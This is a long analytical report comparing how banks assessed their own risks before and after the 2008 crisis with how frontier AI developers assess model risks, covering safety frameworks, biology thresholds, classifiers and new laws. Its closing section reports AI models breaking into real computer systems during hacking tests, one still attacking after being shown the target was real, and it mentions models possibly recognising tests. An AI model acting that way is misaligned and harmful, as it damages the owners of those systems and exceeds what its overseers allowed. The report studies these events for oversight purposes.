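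Later research mostly agrees about large banks. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both capital ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues reported in 2021 that leverage and the ratio of loans to deposits often outperformed more complex measures. The loan-to-deposit ratio reflects how a bank funds itself, which neither capital ratio does. At the end of 2006, Northern Rock had nearly £4 of residential mortgages for every £1 of retail deposits.

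However, McKinsey's *A better way to measure bank risk* found that the best predictor of distress from 2007 to 2009 was a risk-weighted ratio that counted only tangible common equity (ordinary shareholders' money after removing items such as goodwill). This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, since the Basel ratio may have performed badly partly because it counted the wrong things as capital. Haldane and Madouros also found that equity alone predicted failure better than broader measures of capital, and Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that common equity helped banks in the crisis even when measured against risk-weighted assets.

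Banks object that a leverage limit encourages them to take more risk. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, tested this on a large sample of European Union banks and found that the banks did take slightly more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

None of these studies tests ICAAPs, which are confidential. The comparison of large banks does not test the IRB approach either, because it uses ratios from before the crisis, when most banks still applied Basel I's fixed weights to their loans and used their own models only for trading. The comparison is good evidence that regulators needed a simple check on risk weights, but it cannot show that banks' own credit estimates caused the failures.

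### How much blame, and for what?

The internal assessments deserve a small share of the blame for the failures. The credit models and ICAAPs arrived too late to shape the loans and funding that brought banks down. The trading models deserve more blame than these, because they let banks such as RBS build up large positions with little capital. Poor lending, short-term funding and low capital standards did more damage than the assessments.

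The assessments deserve much more blame for failing to reveal the danger, since that was their purpose. Northern Rock's scenarios, RBS's first ICAAP and UBS's risk reports each made its bank look safer than it was. Investors did no better, but they didn't have the banks' internal data. *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better during the Credit Crisis?* found that the large banks investors had favoured in 2006 had especially poor returns in the crisis.

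The blame for false comfort falls in between and is the hardest to measure. Turner wrote that the FSA had given the soundness of banks a lower priority partly because it believed Basel II would itself keep them sound. The FSA, Northern Rock's board and RBS's planners all relied on the new system before it had been through a recession. They might have been complacent anyway, but the models gave them figures to support their confidence.

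## What replaced the pre-crisis regime, and has it worked better?

After the crisis, regulators added checks that depend less on a bank's own judgement, but banks still write ICAAPs, and many still use their own models to calculate Pillar 1 capital. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed and Credit Suisse needed a rescue, although both had reported more capital than the rules required.

### Enough cash for 30 days

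Basel III introduced two liquidity ratios. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the net amount it would pay out in a 30-day crisis. The net stable funding ratio (NSFR) requires enough long-term borrowing and dependable deposits to support the bank's assets over a year.

Regulators decide how much of each kind of funding a bank must assume it will lose. Suppose a bank has £10m of cash and government bonds, £20m of wholesale funding due this month and £55m of retail deposits. If it must assume that lenders renew none of the wholesale funding and savers withdraw 5% of their deposits, it would pay out £22.75m. Its £10m covers 44% of that, so its LCR is 44%. The bank must find another £12.75m of liquid assets or borrow for longer, even if its board considers a freeze implausible, as Northern Rock's did. Under the LCR, banks must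 also assume that lenders will refuse to renew some secured loans, which the SEC's test for Bear Stearns did not require.

Banks in the UK and the European Union also write an internal liquidity adequacy assessment (ILAAP), which covers cash as an ICAAP covers capital. The two assessments overlap. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *The Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP)* (2020), since updated, asked British banks assessing their capital to consider losses from hurried asset sales and the higher cost of borrowing in a crisis.

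### Limits on what a model can save

Basel III also set a minimum leverage ratio, which requires a bank's better-quality capital to equal at least 3% of its total assets and certain commitments, whatever their risk weights. Simple measures like this one identified the weak large banks before the crisis.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed the final version of Basel III, which added an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard risk weights would give. The table applies both limits to a bank that owns only £100,000 mortgages, each with a probability of default of 0.7%, a loss given default of 15% and a standard weight of 30%.

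| Basis of the calculation | Minimum capital per mortgage |
|---|---|
| The bank's own estimates | £1,182 |
| Output floor | £1,740 |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | £3,000 |
| Basel I | £4,000 |

The comparison is approximate, because the leverage ratio counts only higher-quality capital and the rules add further buffers. But it shows how the limits weaken the incentive to understate risk. This bank would not reduce its capital requirement by reporting a lower probability of default, because the leverage ratio would still require £3,000. For a bank with riskier assets, the requirement based on its own estimates might be above both limits, and those estimates would still determine its capital.

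### Scenarios that the authorities write

In 2009 US authorities tested the 19 largest American banking groups against the same severe recession scenario. They estimated that the groups would lose about $600 billion over two years. They found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and they published each bank's results. The government had promised to provide the capital if investors would not, so officials could publish bad results without leaving a bank unable to get the capital it needed.

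British and European authorities now run similar tests. In the US, the results also help set each large bank's capital requirement. Before the crisis, one banker told the Bank of England that staff saw no benefit in running severe tests. A bank can no longer avoid a severe test for that reason.

The weakness of a common test is that every bank depends on the authority's choice of scenario. According to Fortune (2023), even the Federal Reserve's harshest scenarios from February 2022 had inflation below 2% until 2025. Inflation was already above 7%, and the rise in interest rates that followed exposed Silicon Valley Bank.

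### What a good ICAAP contains in 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In its July guide to ICAAPs, the ECB (2026) asks each bank's board to sign a yearly statement saying whether the bank has enough capital and explaining why. A bank may not leave out a risk because it is hard to measure or data are missing. For such risks, the bank must use expert judgement and choose a cautious figure.

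Several of the ECB's expectations address faults that appeared in the crisis:

| Before the crisis | What the ECB expects now |
|---|---|
| RBS chose a 96% confidence level | Assumptions that are, taken together, generally at least as cautious as those in Pillar 1 models |
| UBS left securities it considered hedged out of its risk reports | The bank identifies each risk before allowing for hedges, then judges whether the hedges work |
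| Northern Rock's board thought a closure of all its markets implausible | At least once a year, the bank starts from its own failure and works back to what could cause it (a reverse stress test) |
| RBS's published capital included outside investors' stakes in its subsidiaries | The bank generally counts such money only against losses in the subsidiary concerned |
| Bear Stearns' model checkers sat with the traders | People independent of the model's developers validate it regularly |

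These are expectations, and banks have considerable freedom in how they meet them. The ECB does not prescribe a method for measuring risk, and it accepts several arrangements for independent validation. The loosest is separate staff within the same unit, so the people who develop a model and those who validate it can still have the same boss.

More detailed guidance would create a different problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned that a bank merely trying to copy the supervisor's method is not making its own assessment. If every bank did this in its ICAAP, they would all miss whatever the supervisor had missed.

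### Two hundred investigations of approved models

From 2016 to 2021, the ECB examined whether banks' Pillar 1 models could be trusted. Its staff and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, concentrating on the most important credit models and nearly all the trading models. The ECB published the results in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021).

The investigators recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% of them as serious. Estimates of loss given default were especially weak. For retail and small-business loans, 95% of the investigations that covered these estimates found at least one serious fault in them, compared with 67% of those that covered estimates of probability of default.

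The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but it restricted the use of many models until the banks had fixed the faults. It estimated that these restrictions, together with the model changes it approved, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, the banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The ECB (2021) explained that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated".

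Supervisors had already approved all these models, so the review is strong evidence that approval alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence that banks shaded their models in their own favour, because some of the faults arose when national supervisors interpreted the same rules differently or gave banks little guidance. The ECB also did not test whether the banks that most needed capital had made the most favourable errors.

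The review took five years and was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had undertaken. For some loans that rarely default, the final Basel III rules avoid the need for such checks by no longer letting banks estimate loss given default.

### Silicon Valley Bank changes its assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put most of the new deposits into long-term securities while interest rates were very low. The securities carried little risk of default, but they lost value when rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% loses about a fifth of its value if market rates rise to 4%. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

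The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, published a review of the bank's failure in April 2023. One chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, covers the bank's internal liquidity test. In November 2021 supervisors criticised the test for using unsuitable assumptions about deposits, and SVB built a new one. From July 2022 a rule required the bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive the first 30 days of its own test. SVB repeatedly held too little, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short.

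In October 2022 SVB changed its assumptions about how much its borrowers would draw on their credit lines and how much cash it would need during the day. The changes reduced the liquid assets it needed by about $13 billion, though SVB had not added any cash. In April, when its measure of interest rate risk was over the limit, it had similarly reduced the measured risk by assuming that depositors would stay longer, while keeping the same securities.

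The reviewers could not establish why managers made the October changes. A bank may have good technical reasons to revise a test, particularly a new one. But these revisions made the test easier while the bank was failing it, and the evidence for the April change was poor. Unlike the statistical studies of shading, the official record on SVB shows the order of events inside one bank.

Supervisors knew about the shortfall and the October changes. Like the bank, they called the 30-day shortfall "operational", blaming it on SVB's arrangements for raising cash rather than on a lack of assets. The later review classed the shortfall as a breach of the rule. Supervisors continued to rate the bank's liquidity as satisfactory and planned to examine the new assumptions in 2023. They also began drafting an agreement that would have obliged SVB to fix its risk management, but had not delivered it after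 more than seven months. SVB's supervisory team had about 20 people, far more than RBS's had in 2007.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB that day. In 2008, depositors withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual, a large American savings bank, over 16 days.

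The new checks gave very different pictures of SVB:

| Measure | Result | Did it apply to SVB? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital ratio, end of 2022 | 12.1%, above the requirement | Yes |
| Internal 30-day liquidity test, August 2022 | About $18 billion short | Yes |
| Full LCR, February 2023 | 83%, about $14 billion short | No |
| Reduced LCR for smaller banks, February 2023 | 102.5%, a pass | Not until late 2023 |
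| NSFR | A pass | Not until late 2023, in reduced form |

The Federal Reserve calculated the ratios that did not yet apply to SVB, but cautioned that the bank might have managed its cash differently if they had. SVB's own test gave the clearest warning, more than six months before the run. That was early enough to act on, but neither the managers nor the supervisors acted fast enough. The warning is still a good argument for keeping internal assessments, though Northern Rock's 20 scenarios had given its board no such warning.

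Meeting the full LCR would have given SVB another $14 billion, a tenth of what depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw. The LCR assumes, for example, that non-financial companies withdraw 40% of ordinary uninsured deposits in 30 days, but SVB faced the loss of 85% of all its deposits in two days. The capital ratio was misleading too, because SVB did not have to deduct the fall in value of securities it had not sold. The securities it planned to keep until they matured had lost about $15 billion in value, more than its $13.7 billion of best-quality capital.

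### Credit Suisse meets its requirements

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, had suffered years of scandals and losses. The Swiss supervisor FINMA (2023) found that the bank had met its capital and liquidity requirements and had comfortable liquid reserves in the summer of 2022. Clients then lost confidence and withdrew their money, faster than in earlier runs because they could do it online. By mid-March 2023 the bank was close to insolvency, and the authorities arranged its takeover by UBS.

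Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It also ordered the bank to hold extra capital and restricted some of its business. FINMA argues that it used all its powers and needs more, including the power to impose fines. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the number of reviews makes it hard to blame the bank's failure on inattentive supervision.

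Credit Suisse met its capital requirements partly because its supervisor, FINMA, had eased them in 2017 by granting the bank a "regulatory filter". SwissCommunity reports that the Swiss National Bank had advised against this, and that the filter made Credit Suisse appear to have more capital than it did. FINMA replies that a parliamentary inquiry found the filter lawful and disclosed, but FINMA accepts the criticism that it set no limit on the filter's size or duration.

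According to The Swiss Times' *SNB* (2023), the Swiss National Bank said that its stress test scenarios had assumed an economic shock, whereas the trouble at Credit Suisse came from repeated incidents within the bank. FINMA had reviewed and approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, but the bank could not carry out some of the measures as planned.

The damage in 2023 did not spread as it had in 2008. Higher capital at other banks probably helped, but so did governments and central banks. US authorities protected all of SVB's depositors, including the uninsured, and the Swiss authorities supported the takeover of Credit Suisse. This support makes 2023 a poor test of whether the new rules can contain a crisis on their own.

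### Loosening the rules again

The US had already loosened its rules before SVB failed. A 2018 law raised the asset threshold at which the strictest standards automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve reduced its requirements for banks of SVB's size. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* concludes that these changes, and pressure to reduce the burden on banks, made supervisors slower to act. It also concludes that tougher rules would probably have made SVB more resilient, though they might not have saved it.

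Others dispute this. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The economist Kupiec (2023) told senators that SVB's weakness was obvious from its ordinary regulatory reports, even without a stress test or LCR. This suggests that more rules would have added little, but it also makes the supervisors' delay harder to excuse. An earlier official stress test might not have helped much either, since the 2022 scenarios did not include the rise in rates.

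In November 2025 US regulators relaxed the additional leverage requirement for the country's eight largest banking groups. The change cut the requirement for the groups' main banking subsidiaries by more than $200 billion, but cut it for the groups as a whole by less than 2%. The regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from trading safe government bonds. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, objected that the change would make a large bank's failure more likely.

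On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress tests, which it said would make them more transparent and capital requirements less volatile. The board approved the changes by six votes to one. The Fed will ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders will be able to find errors in the models, and banks will face fewer sudden jumps in required capital. But a bank that knows the models and scenarios in advance can choose assets that do well in the test without being safer, and averaging delays the effect of a bad result.

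The largest change is still to come. In March 2026 US regulators withdrew a 2023 plan for applying the final Basel III rules and proposed a new one, which the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed. A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), says the new plan would cut capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version could have raised them by 20%. *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (Wiener, 2026) argues that the proposal would bring banks back to the mortgage market, which they had largely left to others. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says final rules would help banks plan, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Fed's board is due to vote on 10 December,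 according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

Britain and the European Union have mostly delayed and simplified their bank capital rules. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version of the final Basel III rules by a year, to January 2027, to see what the US would do. That December the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for how much capital the banking system needs, from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. One reason it gave was that banks now measure risk better, which was also the reason for lowering mortgage risk weights in 2007.

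The EU began applying the output floor in 2025 but is phasing it in until 2030. It has also postponed new trading risk rules to 2027 so that its banks would not face them before their American competitors. In December 2025 the ECB proposed merging several layers of capital requirements, saying this would simplify the rules without weakening banks. Supporters of the delays argue that a country that applies the rules alone will lose business to others. But if each authority waits for the US, a looser American rule will give banks in London and Frankfurt a reason to ask for the same.

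## How do frontier AI developers assess their own risks, and who checks them?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It chooses which severe risks to test for, sets its own risk thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release a model. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release. The European Commission can demand stronger safeguards or a model's withdrawal, while the laws of California and New York mainly require developers to publish their policies and report incidents.

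### From a list of risks to a release

Risk assessment starts with a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds apply and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

Each company chooses which risks to assess. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for the automation of research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also includes harmful manipulation.

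The company then describes the ability that would make a model dangerous. OpenAI has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Most such thresholds are set in words, but Anthropic's threshold for AI research is partly numerical, because AI must roughly double the pace of progress to meet it. If a year's work would normally make training nine times as effective, doubling the pace would fit two ninefold gains into one year, making training 81 times as effective.

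Developers test their models with automated question sets, trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous results from the model. A careless test can make a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

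A model that reaches a threshold can still go on sale if the developer judges its safeguards good enough. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model. The developer decides how strict to make them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology.

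News of a fault in the safeguards came a week later. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February. Outsiders could hardly have found this fault themselves, so the disclosure counts in favour of the company's process. But until August they had only the more favourable verdict to rely on.

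AI developers decide for themselves whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior executives decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic's risk reports also weigh a model's risks against its benefits to the world. A bank's capital requirement involved no such trade-off, so RBS could not justify holding less capital by arguing that its loans were useful.

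In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company replaced that approach in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet that industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. OpenAI's framework likewise lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. European bank regulators have used similar reasoning to delay the final Basel III rules.

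### An argument instead of a number

An ICAAP produced a capital figure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead bases its case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, on eight claims. Some are about the models, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive flaw that nobody has noticed. Others are about the company's defences, including that monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from flaws that appear only in some situations. The report also lists ways in which the case might fail. For example, models may recognise more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested. In one section, Claude itself reviews the assessment.

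This format lets a reader see which claim the conclusion depends on most and challenge it, but the result is harder to recalculate. When the FSA doubted RBS's confidence level, it could ask for the same calculation at a higher one, whereas a reviewer who doubts that a flaw is "very unlikely" has no equivalent number to change.

### Did Claude Mythos 5.2 cross the higher biology threshold?

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

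Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known kinds of these weapons. Anthropic had already judged that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, reached CB-1, as it reported in that model's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model.

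The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. To reach it, a model must be able to replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to creating such weapons. Anthropic's policy describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to enable this team to design, test, produce and spread the weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists in the world it would otherwise need.

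Part of the evidence came from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research tasks. One involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from the system card:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Time needed to reproduce the teams' work without the model, as graders estimated it | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5 |
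| Participants who thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophage), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest score for feasibility | 3 out of 10 |
| Quality of the model's judgement | "Subtle yet pervasive" failures, such as overrating how new an idea was |

The first two results show that the model saved the teams a lot of time. If they used the full 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them about seven times as fast. The other two results explain why Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The threshold requires a team to produce a working weapon, and the graders did not think any of these plans was close to feasible.

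Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. The published results do not include that number. The FSA could compare RBS's capital ratio with its guidance, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a feasibility score of 5 would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The evidence supports the decision about this model but gives little idea of how far the model was from the threshold.

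Earlier decisions were also close. In June 2026 Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models (Anthropic, 2026), and in September it acknowledged some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the decision on that model rested mostly on red-teaming that may have involved fewer than ten experts.

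Anthropic also revised the threshold's definition of novel weapons production on 26 May 2026, a few weeks before that difficult decision on Mythos 5. It published the changes so that readers could compare the two versions, and said the new wording tracked the danger better, which may well be right. But unlike banks, which could not change the Basel formula, Anthropic both writes the threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it.

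The definition matters even more for the automation of AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cites this estimate to argue against Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, and Anthropic warns there that researchers can become twice as productive without progress doubling. Both sides can therefore accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

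Crossing CB-2 would not by itself stop a release. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and by advising governments on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry protect models even against well-funded attackers, but this is one of the standards it does not promise to meet alone.

### What the law requires

Company frameworks came first, and GovAI notes that they served as a foundation for the laws in the EU, California and New York. Those laws largely require what some developers were already doing.

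The EU AI Act goes furthest. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

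A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. It must send its framework to the AI Office, part of the Commission, and normally a report on each model before release.

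The AI Office does not have to approve the report. But under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and require stronger safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers resemble the FSA's under Pillar 2 more closely than anything in American law does, though the FSA had to respond to every bank's assessment.

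California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

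SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The legally binding framework may also differ from the developer's best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets SB 53's specific requirements through separate documents, so breaching the policy would not necessarily break the law.

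New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

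| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives the assessment? | AI Office | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public; the new state office |
| Can anyone reject it? | The Commission can find that it breaches the Act | No | No |
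| Can anyone demand stronger safeguards? | Yes | No | No |
| Can anyone block a release? | No approval stage, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €600 million. A single fine of $1 million would be too small to influence its decision to release a model, though a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophic risk might cost it much more.

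### Outside testers and the terms of their access

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who normally get access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes testing by the British institute and a report on the model's abilities from METR, which had also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Such testers can bring skills that a developer lacks, and they have less reason to favour a release. But they cannot require a developer to give them access, or to delay a release if the results concern them.

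The EU code requires its signatories to have their models tested by outsiders, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer looks for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. Anthropic's policy calls for a review by at least one expert, candid and disinterested outside party when a model is capable enough to cross the AI research threshold. Anthropic selects the reviewers. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, has had to approve the choice and can also request a review itself. This gives the reviewers some distance from the managers whose work they examine, although the trust is still part of the company's governance.

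In June 2026, a US executive order asked developers for earlier access to powerful models, giving the government up to 30 days to assess them before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The SEC's scheme for investment banks was also voluntary.

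Officials finalised the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still secret in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so the public could not judge what passing the tests would mean. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests that deal with weapons or hacking, but who runs them and what happens after a bad result need not be secret.

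Within two weeks of the order, a separate government export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, as Montti (2026) reported on 13 June in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*. The company disputed the security concerns behind the directive. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June after a review.

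So a government can overrule a developer quickly. But export controls are meant to restrict who receives sensitive technology. They do not require anyone to examine each developer's risk assessment or decide how much evidence of safety is enough. Anthropic itself argues that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must make a case that their models are safe, and whether each case is good enough.

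### The two regimes side by side

The table follows the order of the UK process before the crisis. "Empty" marks a step with no counterpart for AI developers.

| Step | UK bank under Basel II | Frontier AI developer, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks | Rules name the main risks; the bank adds others | The developer chooses; the EU code names four |
| Set a common measure | The Basel formula, at 99.9% confidence | **Empty.** Each developer writes its own thresholds |
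| Approve the methods | The FSA approves credit models before the bank uses them for capital | **Empty** |
| Write the assessment | ICAAP, for which the board is responsible | Risk report or system card; a model report for the EU |
| Examine it | The FSA reviews every ICAAP | The AI Office can examine EU reports; outside testers take part mostly by agreement |
| Reply with an independent judgement | Individual capital guidance | **Empty.** No authority has to state what level of safety it requires |
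| Enforce a minimum | Capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets | **Empty.** No common minimum level of safety |
| Approve the release | No direct equivalent; a bank needs authorisation to operate | **Empty** |
| Overrule the firm | The FSA can require more capital or restrict the business | EU: the Commission can require safeguards or withdrawal. California and New York: **empty**. US government: export controls, used in June 2026 |
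| Inform the public | Pillar 3 disclosures | Published frameworks and reports, with some material removed |

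## Which of the banks' weaknesses appear in AI developers' assessments?

AI developers' assessments clearly share two weaknesses with the banks' assessments. The developer sets its own standard of severity, and the people who check its work know less than the developer does. The evidence for three other weaknesses is partial or missing.

| Weakness | Example from banking | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
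| The assessment misses the risk that matters | Northern Rock never tested the closure of all its funding markets | Shown for small harms; possible but not shown for catastrophic ones |
| A pass encourages the firm to take more risk | Northern Rock raised its dividend after its models won approval | Possible but not shown |
| The firm sets its own standard of severity | RBS chose a 96% confidence level | Shown |
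| The checker has less information and fewer staff | The equivalent of four and a half people supervised RBS | Shown, though Anthropic has widened access |
| Judgements lean the firm's way | Banks short of capital reported lower risk | Several examples at one company, with some pointing the other way |

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and has let METR read parts that the public cannot. Critics have less to examine when a developer discloses less, so a competitor's shorter list of known faults is not evidence that it assesses risk better.

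### Break-ins during safety tests

About two weeks before publishing its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while the company was testing their hacking skills (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three break-ins. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in,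 which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and nothing else as serious turned up.

Anthropic considers the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow. They kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The setup error therefore explains the models' access to the internet better than their behaviour once they had it.

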